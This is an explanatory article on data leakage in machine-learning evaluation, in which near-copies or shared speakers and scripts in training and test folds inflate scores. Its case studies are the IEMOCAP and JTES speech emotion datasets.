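# Data leakage from near-duplicate samples in training and test folds

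## What a test score estimates and how shared samples distort it

Data leakage in machine learning occurs when a model's training includes information about the test data that the model would not have in real use. The model then gets a score that it cannot match on new data. One frequent cause is overlap between the training and test sets, where some test samples are near-copies of training samples (a reworded question, a second take of a sentence) or come from the same speaker, script or patient.

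Speech and language datasets are prone to this overlap because recording people is expensive and a few speakers usually supply many samples each. IEMOCAP, a widely used dataset for training programs to recognise emotion in a voice, holds about 12 hours of conversation between ten professional actors. The actors worked in five pairs, improvising some dialogues and performing others from a script (Chernykh and Prikhodko, 2017, *Emotion Recognition From Speech With Recurrent Neural Networks*). Different pairs performed the same scripts, so a program can train on one pair's version of a scene and be tested on another's.

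### Training, validation and test data

A model is a program with adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers train it on labelled samples, such as recordings marked with the emotion listeners heard in each, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's answers mostly match the labels. A good match on those samples is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the programming library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that only repeats labels it has already seen, which would score perfectly but predict nothing useful about other samples. Before training, researchers therefore set aside some labelled samples, called the test set, and later score the model on those.

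The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It overstates a model's performance when one class is much larger than the others. Chernykh and Prikhodko sorted IEMOCAP recordings into four emotions, and a dummy model that always answered with the most common one reached 35% accuracy. Its unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of correct answers within each class averaged over the classes, was 25%, the level of guessing. A third measure, AUC, applies to yes-or-no questions. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

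Developers also have to decide how large the model should be, how long to train it and which of several designs to keep. They usually do this by comparing scores on a third portion of the data, the validation set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count this portion as development data, because the choices are adapted to it. They reserve the word "test" for data that played no role in building the model.

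If the dataset is small, a single test set gives an unreliable score. Cross-validation makes better use of the data by testing on every sample. Researchers split the dataset into equal parts called folds, often five or ten. They train on all folds but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. With 1,000 recordings and five folds, they train five models, each on 800 recordings, and test each on the other 200. The reported score combines the five results.

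A test score measures a training procedure more than it measures any single model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted. They found the same for a plain split into training and test data. What the score means therefore depends on how that population is defined.

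### The independence assumption

The mathematics behind these methods assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each sample is drawn separately from the same population, and knowing one sample doesn't help predict another, except by helping to describe the population. If this holds, researchers can split the samples into training and test sets at random, and the test samples will be related to the training samples in the same way that future samples will be.

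According to the scikit-learn manual, the assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed rarely holds in practice. Its example is medical data with several samples from each patient. Samples from the same source form a group. Two recordings of one patient resemble each other in ways that recordings of different patients do not, and a random split can put one in training and the other in test. A group-aware split keeps each group entirely in training or entirely in test.

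Grouped samples also provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Baygin and colleagues use 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits does not help, because signals specific to each person appear in both the training and test folds every time. The scores are similar across repeats, and a researcher may mistake this consistency for reliability.

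### Two routes to an inflated score

Near-copies are one way that shared samples distort a test score. If a test sample differs only slightly from a training sample, a model can repeat the answer it learned for the training sample. A lookup baseline, which only copies the label of the most similar training sample, would do as well on such samples.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how near-copies affect test scores on program code, which programmers copy freely between projects. He trained a model to predict the next word or symbol in JavaScript files. Its accuracy was 49.1% on a test set without near-copies and 55.1% when near-copies of training files were left in. Accuracy on identifiers, the names programmers invent for variables and functions, rose from 8.6% to 17.7%; rare names are hard to predict unless the model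 was trained on a near-copy of the file.

Exact copies in ordinary data tables produce smaller effects on average. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added copies of 20% of the test rows, labels included, to the training data of eight small datasets, and AUC rose by 1.52 percentage points. Several of these tasks were so easy that AUC was already near 1 without the copies, so it could not rise much.

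The second route operates when samples carry marks of their common source and that source predicts the label, even if the samples are otherwise dissimilar. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate it with four imaginary people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease here, and accuracy on people absent from the training data is about 50%. But if each person contributes ten records and the records are split at random, nine of a person's ten records can be in the training data. The program can then learn that every record at 0.4 metres per second belongs to a healthy person. Accuracy reaches 100% because the program identifies each person by speed instead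 of detecting the disease.

Real data behave similarly. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on randomly split movement records identified individual participants with 100% accuracy, so a classifier could predict a participant's diagnosis just by recognizing the participant.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a classifier's score comes from recognising individuals. They shuffled the diagnoses between people but kept the same label on all of one person's records. A classifier trained on the shuffled data can't learn anything about the disease, so its AUC should fall to about 0.5 if the samples are independent. For voice recordings from 22 people, 11 of them with Parkinson's, the shuffled AUCs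 centred on 0.95 under a random split. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. The shuffled scores dropped when the data included more people, because individuals were then harder to tell apart.

Different kinds of leakage require different checks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig (2026)*, an audit of a public archive of time series, looks for duplicates by comparing the stored values, which can be fully automated. For shared subjects, devices or recording sessions, it relies on documentation from the archive and its sources, because two recordings of one person may have no values in common.

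A random split can leak information even when knowing who a sample came from doesn't help predict its label. Saeb and colleagues studied smartphone sensor data from 30 people who each performed the same six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, so a person's identity did not reveal the activity. A random split gave an error of about 2%, whereas the error on new people fell from 27% with very little training data to about 7% with the most. The random split's error was probably lower because each record covers 2.56 seconds and one stretch of a person's walking looks much like the next, so similar records ended up in both the training and test sets.

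Max Little, who reviewed the study by Saeb et al., doubts that splitting by person is a general solution. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), he points out that data can cluster by person and still be i.i.d. This happens if each record comes from picking a person at random and then picking a measurement from that person's range. Splitting such records at random satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, but splitting them by person violates it by giving the training and test data different distributions. The model may then underfit, because removing a person from the training data also removes part of the pattern it needs.

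The argument is sound, but it assumes that the next record will come from someone already in the mixture, and a clinic's next patient is usually someone new. Gaël Varoquaux, the second reviewer, concludes in the same article that researchers must evaluate a diagnostic method for new patients on new patients. Saeb and colleagues had checked this in a simulation, where they could generate new people and measure the true error. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting at random gave one that was far too low. Little also warns of a problem that no split by person will expose, which is that a model can diagnose by age if all the healthy people in a dataset happen to be younger than the patients.

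### The score as a weighted average

A little arithmetic shows how overlap turns into inflation, the gap between the score under a leaking split and the score under a group-aware one. Let p be the share of test samples that have a near-copy in the training data, a_seen the model's accuracy on those samples, and a_new its accuracy on the rest. Then

score = p × a_seen + (1 − p) × a_new.

Suppose 30% of the test samples have a near-copy in the training set (p = 0.3), and the model gets 95% of these right (a_seen) and 60% of the others (a_new). The score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 28.5 + 42 = 70.5%. As a forecast for new data, this is too high by p × (a_seen − a_new) = 10.5 points. Allamanis derives a formula of the same form for datasets with repeated samples, as a weighted average of an unbiased estimate and a "duplication bias".

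A random split makes p large even if each sample has only a few near-copies. With five folds, a test sample's only near-copy lands in one of the four training folds about 80% of the time. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Ten folds raise these figures to 90% and 99%. *E-Waste-Bench (2026)*, a collection of images for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, reports p as the "leakage rate", which is 0.75 for a random split of its images and 0 for a split by near-duplicate group.

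In *Spend Classification Without Leakage (2026)*, DistilBERT, a small language model, sorted purchase records into commodity categories and scored 43.8% under a random split. It scored 54.0% on test rows whose item text also appeared in training and 29.6% on the rest. The overall score is the average of these two scores, weighted by each group's share of the test rows, so about 58% of the test rows had item text that also appeared in training.

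The formula can mislead if a_new, the score on rows without a twin under a random split, is used to estimate the group-aware score. In this case a_new was 29.6%, but a group-aware split gave 40.4%, an inflation of only 3.4 points. The rows without a twin are an unusual selection, probably heavy in rare and awkward purchases, while a group-aware test set also contains common items. Researchers therefore have to split again and retrain to measure the inflation. The formula is also exact only for scores that average over samples, such as accuracy. It holds for UAR class by class, and is only a rough guide for AUC.

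### How leaking validation data favours models that memorise

Overlap can change how models rank, as well as inflate their scores, because a_seen depends on how well a model can memorise. In Sharma's experiment, copying rows raised the AUC of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 2.55 points, and that of logistic regression, which only weighs and adds up its inputs, by 0.65. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran a similar experiment on about 2,000 datasets and found that the gap in inflation between logistic regression and a single unrestricted decision tree widened from 1.1 points at 5% duplication to 6.4 points at 30%.

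A second invented model memorises less than the first and generalises better, scoring 72% on samples with a near-copy in the training set and 66% on new ones. With p = 0.3 it scores 67.8% overall, against 70.5% for the first model, so a developer who compares the two on leaking validation data will keep the first, even though the second is six points better on new data. A clean test set at the end would reveal the chosen model's true score of 60%, but by then the developer would have rejected the better model. Leakage can also make developers train for too long. They often stop when the validation score no longer improves, and if the validation samples are near-copies of training samples, that score can keep rising while the model only memorises.

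*Scoring Without the Engine (2026)* documents a case in which leakage reversed the ranking of two models. The data recorded how several AI search engines treated sources for the same queries, and the original folds let one query appear in both training and test, paired with different engines. Under those folds, a lightweight model built on simple text patterns came within 0.04 of the full model on the ranking score, so the full model's heavier components seemed unnecessary. When the data were split by query instead, the gap was 0.16. The original folds had also placed a probe model with no access to the query above a simple linear model, at 0.485 to 0.401. Under the new split, the probe fell to 0.065 and the linear model to 0.379.

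Test-set leakage does not always change how models rank. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set (2026)*, choosing every model's settings by test score raised the scores almost evenly and barely changed the ranking. When only one model had this advantage, it overtook around half of its rivals on four of the five datasets. Near-copies probably have a different effect because they leak more information. Tuning on the test set affects only a handful of settings, whereas a copied sample in the training data affects all the parameters, and a larger model has more of them to memorise with.

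### Where shared samples stand among the kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the best-known survey of the wider problem. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that document errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 published studies, and found leakage in every field. They call this a lower bound because most of the 22 papers checked only the text of the studies, not the code. A 2022 preprint of the survey had 20 papers and 329 affected studies, so both totals get cited. The survey sorts leakage into eight kinds.

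| Family | Kind | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | Researchers score the model on its training data |
| | Pre-processing on both sets | They fill gaps or rebalance classes using the whole dataset |
| | Feature selection on both sets | They choose the input variables with the test samples in view |
| | Duplicates | The same data appear in training and test |
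| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, such as a blood-pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Some test data are older than the training data |
| | Non-independence | Training and test samples come from the same people or units |
| | Sampling bias | The test set misrepresents the population, for example by omitting borderline cases |

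Near-copies count as duplicates, while samples that share a speaker or patient count as non-independent, so these two sources of inflated scores fall into different categories. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For example, recordings of two actors reading the same line are neither duplicates nor samples from one person. By May 2024, Princeton University's running online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to include 41 papers, covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Fifteen of the papers report duplicates or non-independence among the faults.

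Some kinds of leakage change test scores much more than others. Roth found that computing scaling factors on the whole dataset, a textbook example of pre-processing leakage, barely changed AUC, and Sharma found the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. Allamanis describes such a case. JsNice is a service that restores readable variable names to scrambled JavaScript, and its users often submit bundles that contain some version of a well-known library. The service therefore regularly receives near-copies of its training files, and a test without them would underestimate its accuracy.

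## Different actors performing the same scripts (IEMOCAP)

The overlap in IEMOCAP comes from the way it was recorded. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (*IEMOCAP*, 2008) wanted actors to express emotions in conversation, because a line in a dialogue is more likely to sound genuine than an isolated sentence. From more than a hundred ten-minute plays, they chose three that convey happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state, each with one male and one female role. Seven professional actors and three drama students learned the parts, and each of the five male-female pairs had its own recording session.

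Each pair also improvised eight scenes. Each actor got a short description of the situation and a target emotion, and chose their own words. In one scene, a person tells a friend about their engagement, and both are supposed to be happy. In another, an airline has lost a passenger's luggage, and the passenger is furious while the employee stays neutral.

Each pair performed all this material twice. The motion-capture system could track only one actor's face at a time, so the team moved the markers to the other actor for the second run. The corpus therefore contains about ten performances of every play and every improvised scene. Busso and colleagues cut the dialogues into 10,039 turns, 5,255 from the plays and 4,784 from the improvisations. Turns average 4.5 seconds and 11 words.

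Three people then judged the emotion in each turn, and the emotion with the most votes became its label. They watched the turns in order, so they could also consider what had happened earlier in the story. A single emotion got the most votes in 83.1% of the improvised turns but in only 66.9% of the scripted ones, where the plot moves from one emotional state to another and many lines are ambiguous. Most studies keep only the turns labelled angry, sad, neutral, happy or excited and count excited as happy, which leaves four classes and about 5,500 utterances.

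### Why holding out a session is not enough

Researchers can split these utterances by speaker or by script, but splitting by one does not separate the other. The usual evaluation, leave-one-session-out cross-validation, uses each session as one fold. Each session has its own two actors, so no test speaker appears in the training data. But every session contains every play, so when session 5 is the test set, the training data include about eight performances of each play by the other four pairs, and therefore nearly every scripted line in the test set.

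Sutherland, Magg and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Influence of Dataset Composition for Emotion Recognition*, used 5,616 utterances in the four classes, 2,645 of them scripted. For a model that takes transcripts as input, p, the share of test samples with a near-copy in the training data, could therefore be as high as 47%, even though training and test share no speaker. Test scores should be less inflated for a model that takes audio as input, because another actor's delivery of the same line can differ a lot in pitch, pace and loudness.

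### Folds by speaker and folds by script

Pepino, Riera and colleagues tested this in *Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features*, a 2020 conference paper that they posted online in 2024. Their audio model receives pitch, loudness, voice quality and a coarse description of the sound spectrum, measured in overlapping windows of 32 milliseconds. Their text model receives human transcripts, which the pre-trained language model BERT converts into a list of numbers for each word. They built a small version of each model, with half as many units as the standard design, and a large version, with twice as many.

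They then evaluated these models with three kinds of folds, using five folds each time. They computed AUC for each emotion against the other three and averaged the results.

| Folds | Test speakers also in training | Test scripts also in training | Audio model | Text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | Yes | Inflated | Inflated |
| By speaker (one session per fold) | No | Yes | Little or no inflation | Inflated |
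| By speaker and script (a new session, tested on the third play only) | No | No | Reference | Reference |

The audio model scored higher with random folds, where it could train on the test actors' voices, than with folds that kept those actors out of training. Keeping the test script out as well made little further difference. The text model kept its advantage from random folds when only the actors were held out, as one would expect if it was recognising lines. Pepino and colleagues plot the AUCs without printing the values, so the direction of the effect is clear but not its exact size.

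The folds also changed which text model looked better. Large models overfit more easily than small ones, but with BERT features the larger model's overfitting appeared only when training and test shared neither speakers nor scripts. Someone who used the usual session folds to choose the size of a text model would have missed the overfitting. Pepino and colleagues used the strictest folds for the rest of their paper.

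With those folds, the audio model reached an average recall (UAR) of 56.0% and the BERT text model 55.2%. A text model built on GloVe, an older method that represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence, reached 47.8%. Earlier studies of IEMOCAP had found that text models did much better than audio models. Pepino and colleagues attribute this to folds that let the text models train on dialogues nearly identical to the test dialogues. If they are right, the leak misled researchers about whether words or voices reveal more emotion in this corpus.

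Transcripts still helped on a play that was not in the training data, where models that combined audio and text reached about 65%, nine points above either input alone. The same paper also reports results for MSP-PODCAST, a collection of podcast excerpts in which the test speakers are all new and the speakers do not perform a shared set of plays. Text beat audio there, by 51.0% to 45.7%, and the combined models reached 57% to 59%. Text clearly carries some information about emotion, so the case against the earlier IEMOCAP results concerns the size of its advantage.

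The experiment tested on only one play, whose lines may happen to be harder to classify from words alone. Holding out the script also shrank the training data. The audio model is a useful control because it lost little from the smaller training set, and the third play was evidently not much harder to judge by ear. But a text model may need the extra data more. The experiment also didn't test familiar actors in an unfamiliar play, which would have separated the effects of script and speaker more cleanly.

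The recalls may also be somewhat too high, as Pepino and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the architecture, settings and length of training based on results on IEMOCAP, and five of the ten random starting points used for the final scores were the ones they had tuned on. They also found that the starting point often changed the ranking of the systems, so the 0.8-point gap between audio and text is best treated as a tie.

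### Shared wording

Sutherland and colleagues studied the same problem by measuring overlap in wording. For sentences of various lengths, they counted how many shared words with another sentence in the same dataset. The scripted part of IEMOCAP had the most overlap, followed by a set of YouTube clips called OMG-Emotion, and then the improvised part of IEMOCAP. During cross-validation, a text model gave an unusually large number of the scripted lines a probability above 0.95. The researchers point out that the word "beast" occurs only in angry utterances, so a model trained on the corpus can learn to predict anger whenever someone uses it.

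Their text model had an accuracy of 67.5% on the full corpus and 62.7% on the improvised part alone. The gap of 4.8 points is not a reliable measure of inflation, because the two figures come from different test material. The improvised part also has about half as many utterances to train on and a different mix of emotions. Busso and colleagues found anger in 23% of the labelled scripted turns and 7% of the improvised ones.

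Sutherland and colleagues also trained the model on IEMOCAP and tested it on OMG-Emotion, where its accuracy was 34.5%. Training on only the improvised part gave 35.2%, so the extra scripted data did not help. Both scores are below the 38.5% that a program would get by always answering "neutral", since neutral clips make up 1,794 of the 4,656 samples in OMG-Emotion. The overlap counts and the overconfidence are better evidence against the scripts than these results, which are weak evidence because the model trained without scripts transferred just as badly and a model trained on OMG-Emotion itself reached only 44.2% there.

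In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán and colleagues (2024) also examined the overlap in wording in IEMOCAP and in CLSE, a speech dataset for research on cognitive load. They tested machine-learning models on both datasets and concluded that the labels depend significantly on the text.

Recognising the scene would also help a model, because a single emotion tends to dominate an IEMOCAP dialogue. *AtmosERC* (2026) uses six emotion classes for IEMOCAP and finds that one emotion accounts for more than half of the utterances in 71.0% of dialogues. The figure is 21.2% for EmoryNLP, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

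Models that work from the recording may also rely on the words. Pešán and colleagues suggest that large pre-trained speech models, such as HuBERT, might do so inadvertently. In *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*, Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021) tested a similar model, wav2vec 2.0, which was pre-trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech. Its representations can carry information about words as well as tone, but one of their results is some evidence against reliance on words. A version of the model further trained to transcribe speech should recognise words better, yet its average recall was only 63.8%, against 67.2% for the original. They attribute this to transcription training discarding information such as pitch.

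The question remains open because the 2021 paper used session folds, which it calls standard practice, although all three of its authors had worked on the earlier paper that warned against them. The earlier finding that scripts hardly matter for audio came from a small model that used pitch, loudness and similar measurements and would have had trouble recognising a line of dialogue. The finding may not hold for wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, which have not been tested on new scripts.

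### Testing on the improvised scenes alone

Pepino and colleagues suggest either keeping each script within a single fold or discarding the scripted dialogues. Discarding them is simpler, and several research groups already do it. It removes the memorised lines, which are the closest copies in the corpus. There is also some evidence that the scripted part is poor training material. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), models trained on IEMOCAP's improvised part did best on every corpus tested except the German EMO-DB. But models trained on the Thai corpus did best when they used both its scripted and improvised recordings.

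Using only the improvised part doesn't eliminate leakage, because all five pairs improvised the same eight scenes, though in different words. Busso and colleagues print part of one pair's engagement scene, where the woman says her boyfriend has proposed, and raters marked her as excited. Every other pair's version will also be about a proposal and a wedding, and the instructions asked both actors to be happy. A text model trained on four versions of this scene can label the fifth by its topic.

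Each scene gives its two actors target emotions, so anyone who knows the scene and which person is speaking can easily guess the intended emotion. In three of the eight scenes, both actors have the same target, either happiness or sadness. In four others, one actor is neutral and the other is angry, frustrated or sad. In the remaining scene, at a motor vehicle office, the targets are frustration and anger. The labels come from raters instead of the instructions, but the raters will often have chosen the intended emotion.

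The improvised part is also easier for audio models. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) lists two audio systems tested on each part separately, using random folds. Their UARs were 76.4% and 79.3% on improvised speech but 63.9% and 70.4% on scripted speech. A likely reason is that improvised turns are labelled more clearly. Sutherland and colleagues' text model, however, did worse on the improvised part, which fits the idea that repeated lines help text models. This comparison across studies is loose, but it shows that a score on improvised scenes can't simply stand in for a leak-free score on the whole corpus. Testing on scenes that are new to the model would need folds that hold out scenarios as well as actors, which would remove a good deal of the training data.

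### What guidelines and recent papers require

To make IEMOCAP results comparable, Antoniou and colleagues collected published scores and sorted them into two tables, depending on whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data. Results from three teams, led by Gat, Wang and Feng, appear in both tables, which allows a rough comparison of the same methods with and without speaker overlap. These are all audio systems, and the scores are plain accuracy.

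| System | Random folds | New speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gat et al., HuBERT features | 81.0% | 74.2% | 6.8 |
| Wang et al., HuBERT | 79.6% | 73.0% | 6.6 |
| Wang et al., wav2vec 2.0 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 6.5 |
| Feng et al., spectral features | 75.5% | 68.6% | 6.9 |

The differences are similar across four very different systems. In every row but the first, the test with new speakers used ten folds and the random test used five. Ten folds leave more data for training, so the true gap may be slightly larger. These differences measure only how much sharing speakers raises the scores, because even the scores in the "new speakers" column come from tests on plays that the training actors had also performed.

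The guideline that Antoniou and colleagues propose doesn't mention keeping scripts apart either. It prescribes the four usual classes, 5,531 utterances and ten folds, each with one speaker for testing, one for validation and eight for training. The paper does recommend reporting results for the improvised and scripted parts separately, which would at least reveal a large difference between the two. Antoniou and colleagues also retrained one published model under the guideline, and its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 63.8%. They attribute the drop to the happy utterances, which the original study had left out, but the retraining also replaced random folds with folds by speaker, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed.

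Testing on one speaker at a time creates another problem in a corpus of conversations, because the test speaker's partner ends up in the training or validation data, along with the other half of the same dialogue. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark covering six emotion datasets, also reports that a segment cut out for one speaker often contains some of the partner's speech. It therefore puts both speakers of a dialogue on the same side of the split. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, proposes a standard partition that does the same, with three sessions for training, one for validation and one for testing. This keeps partners together, but all the scripts still appear in the training data.

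Most recent papers also follow the session convention. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) and *Consensus-Guided Shared-Specific Tri-View Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) use leave-one-session-out. *EmoRouter* (2026) trains on the first four sessions and always tests on the fifth. Its system adds text, audio and video in stages and stops when it has enough information to decide. On IEMOCAP, it nearly always stops after text and audio. If familiar scripts make the text look more informative than it would be in a new conversation, the system may be stopping too early.

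Two other papers let the same actors appear in both the training and test data. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) selects its validation and test utterances at random, with no mention of speakers or scripts. *GatedxLSTM* (2025) divides the 151 dialogues at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and keeps every dialogue whole to prevent leakage. This stops neighbouring lines from being split between sets, but every pair of actors performed every scene twice. For any test dialogue, there is about an 80% chance that the same two actors' other performance of the scene is in the training data.

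The session convention can also fail on tasks other than emotion. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) uses IEMOCAP to test whether a model can tell scripted from spontaneous speech, with session 5 as the test set. The labels come from the file names, which mark each recording as script or improvisation. The actors in session 5 perform the same three plays as the actors in the other sessions, so a model that picks up words could recognise the plays and label the scripted recordings correctly without learning how rehearsed speech sounds. The file names would make this easy to check.

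An automated search for duplicates can miss repeated performances of the same script. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, designed an evaluation protocol to prevent leakage in models that predict whether the next turn in a conversation will bring a change of emotion. They fingerprinted the full text of every dialogue and compared the validation and test sets with the training set. They found no duplicates in IEMOCAP, and they describe its session split as the only one among their four datasets that tests on unseen actors. The split does separate the actors, but a fingerprint matches only if two dialogues are identical from the first word to the last. One changed word in a ten-minute play is enough to make two performances count as different texts, and Busso and colleagues did not require the plays to be cut into the same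 turns in each session.

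## One hundred speakers reading the same sentences (JTES)

Every speaker in JTES (Japanese Twitter-based Emotional Speech) read every sentence, so a model can be tested on all four combinations of speakers and sentences seen or unseen in training. The tests on IEMOCAP left out one of these combinations, seen actors performing an unseen script.

Researchers at Tohoku University built JTES from tweets. In *Design and evaluation of prosodically balanced emotion-dependent sentence set based on entropy*, Takeishi, Nose and colleagues (2015) sorted the tweets into joy, anger, sadness and a normal state. An algorithm then picked 50 for each emotion, favouring a balanced mix of speech sounds and pitch patterns. Fifty men and fifty women each read all 200 sentences, making 20,000 recordings. The recordings total 23.5 hours, or about four seconds each, and the speakers were ordinary people, according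 to *大規模感情音声コーパス JTES*, a data sheet from the university's technology-transfer company, Tohoku Techno Arch.

Each sentence belongs to one emotion, so identifying the sentence is enough to predict the label. Identifying the speaker doesn't help, because every speaker contributes 50 recordings of each emotion. A program that could tell which of the 200 sentences it was hearing would score 100% without detecting any emotion. If a random split holds out a tenth of the recordings for testing, the program could learn to recognize each test sentence from the roughly 90 readings of it that remain in the training data.

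### Four splits of the same recordings

Atmaja and Sasou (2021), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, trained a classifier on only acoustic measurements from JTES, without transcripts. They compared four ways of splitting the recordings. JTES has four equally common emotions, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The first of their three experiments gave the following accuracies.

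| Split | Test speakers also in training | Test sentences also in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | Yes | 91.1% |
| New speakers | No | Yes | 87.9% |
| New sentences | Yes | No | 64.4% |
| New speakers and new sentences | No | No | 69.6% |

Holding out speakers lowered the score by 3.2 points, and holding out the sentences as well lowered it by another 18.3. A researcher who followed the usual advice for speech data and only kept the speakers apart would therefore have reported 87.9%, with most of the inflation remaining.

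The speaker effect is about half the size of the 6.5 to 7 point gaps in Antoniou and colleagues' tables for IEMOCAP. The number of speakers may explain the difference. Eight or nine IEMOCAP actors give a model a narrow range of voices to train on, whereas a training set with most of the 100 JTES speakers probably includes someone who sounds similar to any new speaker.

Holding out both speakers and sentences means discarding any recording that pairs a training speaker with a test sentence, or a test speaker with a training sentence. The smaller training set could lower the score by itself, so Atmaja and Sasou repeated the comparison with training sets of equal size. The order of difficulty stayed the same, with new sentences alone the hardest test and the random split the easiest.

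Atmaja and Sasou cite 75.5% for people who judged the emotion in JTES recordings, and 73.4% for an earlier model tested on new speakers and new sentences. Tohoku Techno Arch's data sheet gives similar figures, 75% for people and 73.5% for a deep-learning model. Under a random split, the simple acoustic classifier scored more than 15 points higher than the listeners. A margin that large, which disappears when the sentences are new, strongly suggests that the classifier was using something other than emotion. A smaller advantage could be legitimate, since a machine trains on thousands of examples of how these particular speakers act out anger or joy.

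Yamanaka, Nose and colleagues (2019) report in *Analysis and Subjective Labeling for Emotional Speech Database JTES* that speakers varied in how strongly and in what way they expressed the emotions, and collected listeners' judgements to study the variation. The original label is the emotion of the tweet, so an angry tweet read in a flat voice is still labelled anger, even though the tone may not reveal it. A model that recognises the sentence still gets the label right, so the leak probably helps most on the recordings where a classifier relying on tone would have the least information.

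### How a model learns sentences from sound

A model can recognise a sentence without a transcript because different sentences produce different measurements.

Each vowel strengthens a different set of frequencies in the voice, and consonants such as "s" put energy into the high ones. Standard acoustic features measure the energy in each frequency band many times a second, and researchers often average them over the whole recording. A sentence with many "ee" vowels therefore has a different average from one with many "ah" vowels, whoever reads it. The length of the recording also helps identify the sentence, because a tweet of six characters takes less time to read than one of 28.

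Pitch carries a lot of the emotion in a voice, but it also depends on the words. Standard Japanese distinguishes some words by where the pitch drops. For example, *hashi* means "chopsticks" if the pitch starts high and falls, and "bridge" if it starts low and rises. So two people reading the same sentence tend to raise and lower their voices in the same places.

A classifier trained on a random split of JTES gets about 90 recordings of each sentence, all with the same label. The readers differ in age, sex, speed and acting ability, but those differences largely cancel out over so many readings, while the words stay the same. The model can then learn to associate a sentence's sound profile with anger without representing it as a sentence. It doesn't have to identify all 200 sentences precisely, as long as it can place a recording near others with the right label.

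Atmaja and Sasou similarly attribute the drop to linguistic information in the acoustic signal. They draw on the speech scientist Hiroya Fujisaki, who divided the information in speech into linguistic (the words), paralinguistic (such as attitude and intention) and non-linguistic (such as the speaker's age or emotional state). A single sound wave carries all three kinds, and no standard feature isolates the non-linguistic kind.

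IEMOCAP gives a model much less opportunity to memorise lines than JTES does, which would explain why Pepino and colleagues found that keeping scripts apart made little difference to their audio model on IEMOCAP. Each line in JTES has 100 readings and a single label, whereas a line in an IEMOCAP play has about ten performances, from actors who were free to vary the delivery, and raters could label each performance differently. The IEMOCAP result therefore doesn't show that audio models in general are safe from shared scripts.

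In *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018) found an even larger effect. A minor change to the data split of a popular emotion dataset lowered accuracy by about 55 points, and they concluded that the classifier had learned the linguistic content instead of the emotions. This can happen only if the sentences predict the labels, as they do in JTES. If speakers say every sentence in every emotion, recognising the sentence doesn't help. The size of the leak therefore depends on how the dataset pairs sentences with emotions, which a researcher can check before training.

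### Why new sentences alone looked harder

In the table, the classifier did worse on new sentences from familiar speakers (64.4%) than on new sentences from new speakers (69.6%), a result that surprised Atmaja and Sasou. Training on a speaker's other recordings might not help, but it is hard to see how it could hurt. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap, since the split that holds out only sentences can keep more recordings for training than the split that holds out both sentences and speakers.

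The most likely explanation is the choice of test sentences. Atmaja and Sasou's diagram of the splits shows that the sentence-only test holds out one sentence per emotion. With 100 speakers and four emotions, the test set has 400 recordings but only four different sentences. If one of those sentences happens to have a sound profile similar to sentences of another emotion, the model may misclassify it for most of the 100 speakers.

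The other test's composition is less clear. It also has 400 recordings, but the diagram labels it as two speakers and one sentence, which would give only eight recordings across the four emotions. Ten speakers reading ten sentences per emotion would give 400, and a later study used a test with that composition.

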